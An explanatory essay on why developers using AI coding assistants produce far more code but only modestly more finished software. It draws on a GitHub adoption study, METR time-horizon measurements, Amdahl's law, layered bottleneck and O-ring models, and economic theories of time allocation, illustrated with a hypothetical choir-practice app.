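# Why developers with AI coding assistants may build less than expected

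## What the paradox is and how building is measured

AI coding assistants are tools that write or edit code for a developer. They range from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines while the developer types, to autonomous agents, which take a task and return finished changes. Developers who use them produce far more code than before, but the number of finished programs has grown much less. This gap is the productivity paradox of AI-assisted programming. The name recalls a 1987 remark by the economist Robert Solow that heavy spending on computers had yet to show up in productivity statistics.

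In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that adopting the whole range of AI assistants, up to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of changes to a program) by about 180% and releases (packaged versions offered to users) by about 30%. At those rates, a group of developers that used to make 100 commits and 10 releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases, instead of the 28 releases it would make if releases had grown as fast as commits.

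### Three different claims

Discussions of the gap often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that developers finish less with AI than they would without it. A 30% rise in releases is evidence against this as a general rule, although the average can rise even if some developers slow down on some tasks.

The weaker claim, of a shortfall, is that developers build more but the increase is smaller than expected. The size of the shortfall depends on whether one expects finished software to grow as fast as code, as fast as developers feel they are working, or as fast as the tools improve on tests. The expectation may also be wrong. Nobody has established that releases should rise one for one with commits, since a developer can put a hundred extra commits into improving a single release. A count of releases would not show that improvement, and Demirer and colleagues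 acknowledge that they can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

Another claim is that developers do finish more programs, but hardly anyone uses the additional ones. This claim is about demand, so it could hold even if AI made every step of the work ten times faster.

A slowdown would suggest a problem with the tools or with how people use them. A shortfall could come from any step that AI has not sped up, or from developers spending the time they save on something else. Unused software could mean that developers chose the wrong projects, or that users have not found the right ones yet. The same developer can have both a shortfall and unused software.

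### From an idea to a user

Suppose a developer sings in an amateur choir whose members keep losing the practice recordings the conductor emails them. The developer decides to make a small app that lets singers pick a piece and a voice part and play the recording at a slower speed.

Before writing any code, the developer has to decide whether the app is worth making, whether a shared folder would do just as well, and which features the first version can leave out. The developer then writes lines of code, which are stored in files. Once the speed control works, the developer saves the related changes with a short description as a commit. Commits are the basic unit of record-keeping in software because the developer can undo any of them later. All the app's commits are kept in one repository, which stores the project's code and history.

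In a team, the developer next opens a pull request to propose a set of changes. Colleagues review them and may ask for revisions, and then someone merges them into the main code. A developer working alone can skip this step and save changes directly to the main code. When the app seems good enough, the developer packages it as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. The singers still have to hear about the app, install it, and keep opening it after the concert.

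Demirer and colleagues treat these stages as a hierarchy, from single lines of code at the bottom to releases at the top, in which each level combines units from the level below. Moving up a level takes additional effort for review, coordination and design, so a count at a low level can rise while nothing changes at the top. If an agent uses 5,000 lines to build the choir app and the developer could have written it in 2,000, the line count is more than twice as high, but the app does the same job for the singers.

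Counting releases has its own problems because they are rare. Before adopting autonomous agents, developers in the GitHub sample averaged about 5.5 commits and fewer than 0.4 releases a week, and most published no releases during the baseline weeks. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude those developers from the release estimate because a percentage change from zero is undefined. The choir app would be left out of that estimate if it were the first thing its author had published. Many websites would also be left out because they can go live without a packaged release.

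### Three generations of tools

GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted assistant built on a language model, in June 2022. It was an autocomplete tool that used the surrounding code, or a comment in plain English, to suggest the next few lines, which the developer could accept or ignore. Chatbots followed at the end of that year, and many developers began copying and pasting code from them.

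Supervised agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task to a tool such as Claude Code or Cursor, and the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents followed within months, and GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025. The developer assigns it a written task, as they would a colleague, and the agent makes and tests the changes on a separate virtual computer, then opens a draft pull request for the developer to review.

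In the choir app, autocomplete might finish the line that sets the playback speed. A supervised agent could build the whole speed control while the developer watches. An autonomous agent could take the request "let singers loop a difficult passage" and return a pull request. A developer who never needed pull requests before could then have many to check.

The table follows Demirer and colleagues' account of where each kind of tool enters the work.

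| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | Speeds up the developer's own writing of lines | No role | No role |
| Supervised agent (early 2025) | Writes and edits; the developer approves | Helps the developer, for example by summarising changes | No role |
| Autonomous agent (mid-2025) | Writes and edits alone | Produces them, usually for the developer to review | No role |

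The last column is part of their model of how the tools work in practice. An agent is technically able to package a release when a developer asks for one. The rows also overlap in real use. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can both work either under supervision or alone, and developers who took up an autonomous agent then used supervised agents about five times as much as before. The 180% figure therefore describes a combination of tools.

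Those tools have since improved a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a given chance of completing. To find the 50% horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

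In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task leading models could complete had doubled every four months on METR's original plot. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress on the checkable tasks was still exponential.

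A model with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours may not be able to deliver a first choir app, even though sixteen hours of skilled work might be enough to write the code. At that length, the model is expected to fail about half the time, and task length alone is a poor guide to which tasks it will fail. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and the people it times start with little background, like new hires. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, the models' performance dropped substantially.

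The gap is wider on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Even on this task, the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Deciding whether a choir needs an app is more like this task than like writing a speed control, because the answer comes late and no automatic test can provide it.

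The agent users in the GitHub study adopted their tools during 2025, and the activity data end in March 2026. The headline estimates of 180% and 30% therefore reflect the use of models with much shorter horizons than those available at the end of 2026, and either figure may have changed since.

### Why no single measure has won acceptance

Researchers have studied developer productivity for decades without agreeing on how to define it. Early measures counted lines of code, which makes long-winded code look productive and penalises developers who delete unneeded code. Commit counts depend on habit, since some developers commit every small step and others commit once a day. Completion time is easier to interpret when the task stays the same, but developers rarely build the same thing twice outside an experiment.

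Research on AI assistants has the same problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports and recorded everything each treated as a sign of productivity or something closely related. It found 187 different signs, which it calls markers, ranging from counts of pull requests to interview remarks about saved time. A typical study used about five.

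Twenty-seven of the papers explicitly set out to study productivity. They relied heavily on measures of time, code and repository activity, and almost never considered developers' well-being. The reviewers found the other 18 using SPACE, a 2021 framework that divides productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Including those papers makes stress, fatigue and satisfaction much more prominent. These factors may determine whether someone building a choir app in the evenings finishes it.

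Even studies that use the same marker may not be comparable. Some papers measured "task completion time" directly and reported it in minutes or as a percentage change, while others used developers' ratings of how much time the tool had saved. Wittig and colleagues concluded that readers can usually compare only the direction of such findings (faster or slower), not their size.

Results based on developers' perceptions favored the assistants more often (71% of 90 results) than those based on objective measurements (55% of 77). The wording of survey questions may explain part of the difference. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower, and the answer scale does not separate the two. The comparison is also rough, because several results often came from one paper and the studies covered different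 tasks. It gives a reason to treat self-reports and measurements separately, but it does not estimate how much developers overrate their own speed.

The short duration of most studies is a more basic limitation. Thirty-four of the 45 papers observed or questioned their developers only once, and just six followed them over a long period. Timing a single session can show whether somebody writes the speed control faster, but not whether the choir has its app months later.

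### One person in every role

Most software work in companies is divided among several people. A manager or a group decides what to build, a developer writes it, colleagues review it, and others may release and sell it. The choir developer does all of this alone, which changes what a faster coding tool can do.

A developer working alone can immediately use time saved on code for any other step, without reorganising a department or waiting for a colleague. But all the steps have to fit into the same few evenings, and skill at one does not carry over to the next. A good programmer may be bad at writing to strangers, such as people who run choirs. Checking suffers too, because the developer reviewing the agent's pull request also wanted the feature finished that night.

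An individual can also stop working on a project when it no longer interests them, without explaining why to anyone. When a company abandons a product, there is usually a record of the decision and the budget. An abandoned side project leaves a repository with no recent commits, which looks the same as a finished project that needs no more work. Some developers never meant to publish. If the choir developer builds the app, uses it to learn the tenor part and shows it to nobody, the app is finished and useful, but no count of releases or app downloads will include it.

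## Theory of why faster coding can leave total output almost unchanged

If AI speeds up coding but not the other steps in getting an idea to users, those steps limit how much more a developer can finish. Amdahl's law gives this limit.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose coding takes up a share p of the work and a tool makes it s times faster. A program that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s. In the same number of hours, the developer's output is therefore multiplied by

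1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If coding is 30% of the work, coding ten times faster gives 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37 times the output. Infinitely fast coding gives 1/0.7, or 1.43 times. If the choir app would take 40 evenings, 12 of them spent on code, the tenfold tool saves 10.8 evenings, and even a tool that wrote code instantly would save only 1.2 more.

A 30% share is realistic for companies. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development cycle, which would place the limit between 1.33 and 1.54. Someone working alone has no meetings and may spend a larger share of their time on code. If that share were 60%, a tool that made coding ten times faster would more than double output, so the law does not predict a small gain for everybody.

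Amdahl's law began as an argument about computer hardware. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl questioned whether many processors working in parallel would make computers vastly faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping" for managing data, and these apparently had to run one after another. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but probably could not cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential speed. Effort spent on parallel speed would be wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. Amdahl made this case in words and numbers, and the general formula came later.

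When applied to software, the formula assumes that every finished program needs the same amount of code. A developer who finishes 37% more apps should then also write 37% more code. But on GitHub, commits rose by about 180% and releases by about 30%, so the amount of code behind each release must have changed. Explaining this requires a model in which the amount of code per program can vary.

### A model with layers

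Demirer and colleagues built such a model from their hierarchy of stages, with six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. For every layer above the first, one equation describes how the output from below combines with new effort:

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here y is the layer's output, x is the output of the layer below, and e is the effort at this layer, including any help from AI. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of x relative to e. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ.

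That number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce checking. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can add to output. As σ approaches 0, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and a surplus of either adds nothing to output.

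Now suppose AI multiplies the output of the layer below by A, while effort at this layer stays the same. The layer's own output rises by the factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ is the percentage by which this layer's output would rise if the output of the layer below rose by 1%. It measures how heavily the layer depends on the material it receives. G is the pass-through, the part of the gain that reaches the next layer.

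As an example, we assume σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3, and θ = 0.5. A 2.8-fold gain, the size of the rise in commits on GitHub, then becomes a 1.24-fold gain after one layer and a 1.10-fold gain after two. Even an infinite gain becomes only 1.26-fold after one layer, so a 2.8-fold gain already provides almost everything that faster coding can contribute.

The result is very sensitive to σ. The table keeps θ at 0.5 and shows how much output rises one layer up.

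| σ | After a 2.8-fold gain below | After an infinite gain below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | No limit |

The rows differ moderately for gains of the size developers have seen, but far more in what they imply about future tools. Better code generation would help a developer whose σ is 0.25 only a little, but it could still help one whose σ is 0.75 a great deal.

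Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75 from GitHub records of autocomplete users, though they call the model "highly stylized". With those values, a 2.8-fold rise in commits would lead to 1.52 times the pull requests, 1.29 times the projects and 1.19 times the releases. Even infinitely many commits would raise releases by only 20%. With a θ of 0.75, three quarters of a gain passes through each layer only if the gain is very small. Here, a 180% rise in commits becomes a 52% rise in pull requests.

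In the model, whenever σ is below 1, most of the gain is lost at the first human step above the AI's work. In the example with θ = 0.5, a gain of 180% falls to 24% at that step, then to 10%, then to 4%. Code is so plentiful relative to checking at the first step that most of the extra code is surplus. At the next step, the two inputs are closer to balance, so a larger fraction of the gain gets through.

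Final output can rise smoothly in the equation, but a project either publishes a release or does not. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret final output as the quality of the released software. Their data are counts of releases, not measures of quality, so a good fit between the equation and the data is weaker support for the model than it may appear.

### Helping a person and producing work to review

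AI enters each layer through the effort term, e, in one of two ways. It can help a person do the work, in which case e = Bh, where h is the person's time and B is the factor by which AI raises what an hour achieves. Autocomplete works like this for lines of code. Or AI can produce work that a person has to review:

e = min(a, φr)

Here, a is the amount of work the AI produces, r is the time spent reviewing, and φ is how much AI output the person can check per unit of time. The minimum means that the smaller of production and checking capacity determines the result.

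Suppose an autonomous agent returns 20 changes to the choir app, and the developer has two hours and can check four changes an hour. The developer ends up with eight usable changes, and would still have eight if the agent returned 40. Only faster checking (a higher φ) would help, for instance if the changes became reliable enough to need only a quick look, or if the agent demonstrated each one in a short video. As φ grows without limit, the person is no longer needed at that layer. In the model, this limit is full automation.

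If AI cost nothing and needed no prompting, B and φ would have the same effect, since each multiplies an hour of the developer's time. In that case, an agent is useless if checking its changes takes the developer as long as writing them would, however fast the agent works. A time horizon of many hours is weak evidence about φ, because longer work can also take longer to check.

Counting unreviewed work as worthless is too strict for someone working alone. The choir developer can try the new speed control once, see that it works and keep it without reading the code. The feature may serve the singers well, or it may fail at a rehearsal. The model leaves out unreviewed work that turns out partly wrong, so it can't be used to compare the time saved by skipping review with the repairs that may follow.

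A tool's effect on final output also depends on the layer at which it enters, because a gain that starts closer to release passes through fewer human steps. Autocomplete enters at lines of code, five steps below a release, while an autonomous agent that produces pull requests enters two steps below. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5 throughout, a 2.8-fold gain in lines raises final output by about 1%, and the same gain in pull requests raises it by about 10%. A 20% gain at the project layer, one step below a release, raises it by 8%. A tool that modestly improves getting projects ready to publish could therefore raise output more than one that greatly speeds up writing lines.

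### O-rings and weak links

In economics, the idea that one step can hold back all the others goes back at least to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Its main idea, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is that when every step has to go well for the product to have value, the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up.

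If an app needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of going right, the chance that all five do is 33%. Perfect coding raises it to 41%, while lifting every step to 90% raises it to 59%. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), also concluded that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. In this example, perfecting one of the other steps adds 8 percentage points if the coding is still fallible and 10 if it is perfect.

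O-rings and bottlenecks differ mathematically, though economists often mention them together. O-ring models multiply inputs, which corresponds to σ = 1, so output has no ceiling as long as an input can keep growing. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks, makes a worker's output the square root of the product of the two inputs. Each time one input quadruples, output doubles. The five-step app has a ceiling only because no step can be better than perfect. With σ at 0.25, the ceiling would exist even if coding could improve forever.

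Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning, which he calls weak links, to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Demirer and colleagues connect their model to his result that fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s). If a task that accounts for 2% of spending became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2%.

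This is the same expression as the limit in Amdahl's law. The layered formula also becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0.5, because ρ is then −1 and the pass-through becomes 1/[(1 − θ) + θ/A]. But the share refers to working time for Amdahl, spending for Jones, and the responsiveness of output in the layered model. At σ = 0.25, the layered model gives a lower ceiling than Amdahl's or Jones's.

### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

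Amdahl's law requires a figure for coding's share of the work but doesn't define what counts as coding. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) offered a way to separate coding from the rest of the work. The essential difficulty of software is working out the ideas: what information the program handles, how the parts relate and what should happen in every case. The accidental difficulty, meaning difficulty not inherent in the task, is expressing those ideas in a programming language and getting them to run on a real machine.

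In the choir app, someone has to decide what happens when a singer slows a recording down and then switches from the tenor part to the bass. The bass part could start from the beginning or continue from the same bar, at full speed or at the slower one. That decision is part of the essence of the program, unlike typing the code that carries it out.

Brooks then used the arithmetic of Amdahl's law to argue that removing all the accidental work would make developers ten times as productive only if that work took up more than nine tenths of their effort. He doubted that it did, because earlier inventions had already removed so much of it. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, which spare the programmer the details of the machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks did not measure the share of accidental work that remained, and presented his view of it as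 a belief.

Brooks did not expect AI to change this, since the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also found it hard to imagine generating programs from a statement of the problem, except in a few well-understood fields such as sorting. Coding agents now do this for a wide range of requests. The nine-tenths rule is arithmetic and still holds, but agents do more than the accidental work. A developer who asks for a way to loop a difficult passage gets back a feature for which the agent has already made many small design decisions. The developer still has to judge whether those decisions are good for singers.

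Faster coding could also speed up the essential work. Brooks argued that people cannot fully specify the software they want until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. AI makes prototypes much faster to build. The choir developer could make three versions of the player in one evening and learn from the singers which to keep, instead of guessing and rebuilding later.

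Amdahl's formula leaves this out because it assumes that faster coding doesn't change how long the remaining 70% of the work takes. If prototypes saved a quarter of the other 28 evenings and coding were ten times faster, the app would take 22.2 evenings, and output would rise by 80% instead of 37%. The quarter is only an illustration, and the saving depends on singers actually trying the versions.

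### When freed time moves to the slow step

The pass-through formula assumes that human effort at the higher layers stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification and accept it because the full problem has no neat solution. The assumption fits solo developers especially badly because they can move time between steps at will.

In a two-step example, a developer starts with ten hours split equally between coding and checking. Assume this is the best split at the time and σ is still 0.25. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and the hours stay the same, output rises by 24%, as before. If the developer shifts the hours to get the most finished work, about 3.2 go to coding and 6.8 to checking, and output rises by 52%. With infinitely fast coding, all ten hours go to checking and output reaches 2.52 times its original level, compared with 1.26 times if the hours stay equally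 split.

Amdahl's law already assumes that developers move time between stages in this way. Its 1.37-fold increase in output depends on a developer saving 10.8 evenings on one app and spending them on every stage of the next. If apps still needed every stage in fixed proportions but developers could not move hours between stages, faster coding would not increase output.

Even when developers move time from coding to other work, the amount of code can grow much more than the amount of finished software. Suppose coding takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times faster. With σ still at 0.25, the best new division of hours produces about 2.6 times as much code and 1.3 times as much output, close to the rises in commits and releases on GitHub. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that developers failed to move their time, and an estimate of σ that assumes fixed effort could be wrong if they did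 move it.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, show how moving a worker's time between tasks can have a much larger effect. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, and a machine takes over some of the tasks at a given quality. The worker can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, a mechanism they call "focus". Imas works through a version in which each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it and the qualities are multiplied together.

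Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of five tasks, and AI takes over one of them and does it equally well. The worker can now spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, making each 1.25 times as good. Multiplied together, these four improvements raise output by a factor of 1.25 to the fourth power, or 2.44. Output would still rise as long as the AI did its task more than about 41% as well as the worker had.

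A gain of 144% from automating a fifth of the work sounds implausible, and it depends on quality rising in proportion to hours without limit. Another half hour on the choir app's description may improve it, but the tenth half hour will not. The developer may also be bad at the remaining task or dislike it. Some steps are mostly waiting, for singers to try a prototype or for a colleague at a company to review a change, and the developer's freed hours do little to shorten the wait.

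The speed of the adjustment matters at larger scales too. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, assumes that tasks complement one another, so the faster workers move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, the less those tasks limit output. An individual can change plans in an evening, but learning the skills for a new task can take one person as long as it takes a whole economy.

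### When AI takes over the later steps

Improving the slow step has a far larger effect than speeding up coding again. In the example with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, a 2.8-fold gain in code raises the next layer's output by 24%. Doubling the code gain to 5.6-fold would raise the increase to only 26%. Doubling the amount the developer can check, with the code gain still at 2.8-fold, would raise it to 127%. If AI made both inputs 2.8 times as plentiful, output would also rise 2.8-fold.

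Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck moving up the chain as tools advance from writing lines to writing pull requests, and they think the gap may narrow. Amdahl's law suggests that the gains could be slow at first. Making 30% of the work instantaneous multiplies output by 1.43, 60% by 2.5, and 90% by 10. A developer could therefore see moderate results from impressive tools for several years, then a sharp rise once few human steps remained.

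Automating most of a step can also save less time than the percentage automated suggests. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that the success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the remaining cases take. If AI could approve 90% of code changes without help, but the other 10% had always taken 40% of the reviewing time, reviewing would become 2.5 times faster, not ten times. The developer would also have only the difficult cases left to practise on.

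Even people who accept that bottlenecks matter disagree about how soon the remaining steps will be automated. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, because large gains require automating the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that automation helps mainly by replacing people, who improve slowly at a task, with machines that improve quickly.

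Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that they are too cautious about when that replacement will happen. Their fastest scenario has annual growth reaching 13% by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by then. These forecasts cover whole economies, including farms and hospitals. A solo developer has fewer steps to automate, and most of them are done on a computer, so the constraint could ease much sooner for a solo developer than for the whole economy.

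## Theory of how a person responds when building becomes cheaper

The calculations so far mostly assume that a developer keeps working the same hours. An employer may require this, but people who build in their own time can stop when they have built as much as they want. If a small app takes ten hours instead of forty, its author can spend the other thirty on three more apps or on something else.

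### Time as a cost

*A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) treats a household as a small factory that combines the things it buys with its own time. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, so its full cost is the ticket price plus the value of what the person could have done instead. A tool that takes 40 hours to build therefore costs $2,000 to someone who could have earned $50 an hour. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours, the tool costs $500 plus any AI fees.

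When building takes less time, two opposing effects influence how many hours a person spends on it. The substitution effect makes building more attractive relative to other uses of time. The income effect arises because the tools the person already wanted now take fewer hours to build, which leaves the person better off and able to use the gain for anything they value. Becker worked out both effects for a case in which everything people do outside their jobs takes less time. The substitution effect would draw them away from paid work, while the income effect would make them want more goods and so work more to pay for them. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

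AI may also raise what an hour of paid work earns. Becker showed that if paid and unpaid time become more productive at the same rate, their relative cost stays the same and the substitution effect disappears. For example, if a freelancer's rate rises from $50 to $200 an hour while the time needed to build a tool falls from 40 hours to 10, building it still means giving up $2,000 of paid work.

Few freelancers can expect a rise like that, because competition passes much of the gain to others. Jiang, Park and colleagues, in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found longer working hours and less leisure among people whose jobs were more exposed to AI. The effect was larger where workers had little bargaining power and firms or consumers captured the gains. The diaries end before coding agents appeared, but the findings give reason to doubt that faster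 work automatically leaves people more time for their own projects.

### Three tools a year

Suppose a person has five free hours a week, or 260 a year, and wants three small tools a year. Each tool takes 40 hours, so building takes 120 hours and leaves 140 for other things. An AI assistant then cuts the time per tool to 10 hours. The person could now build 26 tools a year instead of six, but may still want only three.

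| Case | Tools a year | Hours building | Remaining hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 120 | 140 |
| Same list, saved time goes to rest | 3 | 30 | 230 |
| Same list, saved time goes to paid work | 3 | 30 | 140, plus 90 paid |
| List grows to eight | 8 | 80 | 180 |
| List grows to twelve | 12 | 120 | 140 |
| List grows to twenty | 20 | 200 | 60 |

With a fixed list of software to build, the person works four times as fast but finishes no more than before, even though no step in the process is slow. They save 90 hours, which would bring in $4,500 at $50 an hour. If the list grows to eight, output rises by 167% and total building time still falls by a third.

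People may want to build only a few tools, partly because tools take time to use as well as to build. In his Nobel lecture, Becker observed that goods have multiplied in rich countries while the day still has 24 hours, so time becomes more valuable and additional goods may become less valuable. For example, a singer with two hours a week to practise has little use for a fifth practice app.

But people may also think of new things to make once making them is easy. Counts, of UC Berkeley's business school, describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company that found employees with AI took on a broader range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

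### When cheaper building takes more hours

The price elasticity of demand measures how much the quantity people want changes when the price changes. It differs from σ, the elasticity of substitution in the bottleneck models. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity by about 0.5%. For someone building their own tools, the price is mainly the hours each tool takes.

If the elasticity ε is constant, making the work s times faster multiplies the number of tools by s^ε. Each tool takes 1/s as long, so total hours change by a factor of s^(ε − 1) and rise only if ε is above 1. For a person with a fixed list of tools to build, ε is zero. In the example, where s is 4, an elasticity of 0.5 gives six tools in 60 hours. An elasticity of 1 gives twelve tools in 120 hours, the same total time as before, and 1.5 gives 24 tools in 240 hours, almost all the time the person has.

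When greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total, economists call it the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that England's coal consumption had soared after James Watt introduced a steam engine that used coal more efficiently. By contrast, when farms became far more productive, people did not eat proportionally more, and farming's share of American employment fell from 40% in 1900 to less than 2% in 2024.

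Coal use grew partly because industries that had never used steam engines began to buy them. Similarly, the total hours people spend building software could rise because newcomers start to build, even if every experienced developer spends fewer hours on it. So a Jevons effect for software as a whole would be weak evidence of whether a given developer builds more.

Nobody has a good estimate of ε for personal software. The closest evidence comes from other computer tasks at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the browsing records of American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that choose to use ChatGPT may differ from others, so they predicted adoption from how much of a household's 2021 browsing ChatGPT could have replaced. They estimated that adoption sharply increased leisure browsing but had little effect on time spent on productive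 sites, such as those for education and job hunting.

Blank and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had roughly doubled people's efficiency at these tasks and that people had taken the gain as leisure. In their model, as in the formula above, time on a task rises after a speed gain only if its elasticity is above 1, and they put the elasticity of productive browsing below 1. Their conclusion needs caution because they observed how long people spent on the sites but not how much they got done, so the efficiency gain comes from the model. Their data showed how the elasticities of productive and leisure browsing compare, but they had to assume the overall level. Time saved on chores also does not easily explain the estimated 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing, especially since productive browsing did not fall.

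Employees also appear to take some of the gain as rest. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that recent users of AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The correlation between the time workers saved and the change in their output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh attribute this mainly to workers taking more breaks on the job, which makes sense if employers expect a fixed amount of work. But both numbers are based on workers' own estimates, and errors in such estimates can hide a real correlation. Solo developers may also respond differently, because they have no quota to meet.

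### Whether people work to a target

A person with a fixed list of things to build stops when the list is done. This would be a more plausible explanation for why developers build less than expected if people in other kinds of work also commonly stop when they reach a target. Economists have debated for decades whether New York taxi drivers stop work when they reach an earnings target. The drivers typically rent a cab for a shift, keep the fares and can go home early.

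*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) compared drivers' hours with their hourly earnings in three samples totaling fewer than 2,000 shifts. In two of the samples, drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. Inexperienced drivers had an average elasticity of about −1, meaning that when they earned 10% more per hour, they worked about 10% fewer hours and took home about the same amount. Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers, or at least new ones, decide how long to work one day at a time. Many economists took the finding as evidence that drivers aim for a daily income.

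Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated the analysis with more than five million shifts and found the opposite, that drivers worked longer when hourly earnings were higher. Errors in recorded hours can bias such estimates. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so a record that overstates a driver's hours also understates the hourly earnings, and the two appear to move in opposite directions. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but they had few drivers to compare. Farber applied a similar correction to far more data and estimated an elasticity of about 0.59. Only about 2% of regular day-shift drivers, and far fewer night-shift drivers, had an elasticity below −0.25. New drivers also responded more to higher hourly earnings as they gained experience.

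In an earlier reply, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, Farber had argued that a driver's decision to stop should depend much more on the hours already worked than on the money earned so far. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) found that money does matter, but mainly money earned recently. For a driver eight and a half hours into a shift, earnings 10% above normal raised the chance of stopping by 3%. If the extra money had come in the last hour, the chance rose by 10%, while extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference. Thakral and Tô suggest that drivers do have an earnings target, but that it adjusts to unexpected earnings within hours.

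A target that adjusts so quickly might explain why a developer stops for the night after finishing a feature early, but not why the same developer builds only three tools in a year. A lasting fare rise is a closer parallel to AI than one good day, because the driver can expect the higher earnings to continue. Farber cites a study by Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller of two such rises, in 1996 and 2004, which found an hours elasticity of −0.2. Drivers worked slightly less but still earned more. This elasticity corresponds to an ε of 0.8, since hours change by a factor of s^(ε − 1). The person in the example would then build about nine tools in 91 hours.

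Nine is a rough guess, because it extrapolates from the response to a fare rise to a fourfold gain in speed. Money is also useful for almost anything, whereas someone who has an app for slowing down choir recordings may have no use for a second one. The taxi studies are therefore good evidence against a widespread habit of stopping at a fixed total, but weak evidence on whether people run out of things worth building.

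### Cost as a filter on ideas

Suppose the person in the example has ten ideas for tools and would spend at most 100, 70, 50, 30, 25, 20, 15, 12, 8 and 5 hours building them, respectively. If each tool takes 40 hours, only the first three are worth building, but if that falls to 10 hours, the first eight are.

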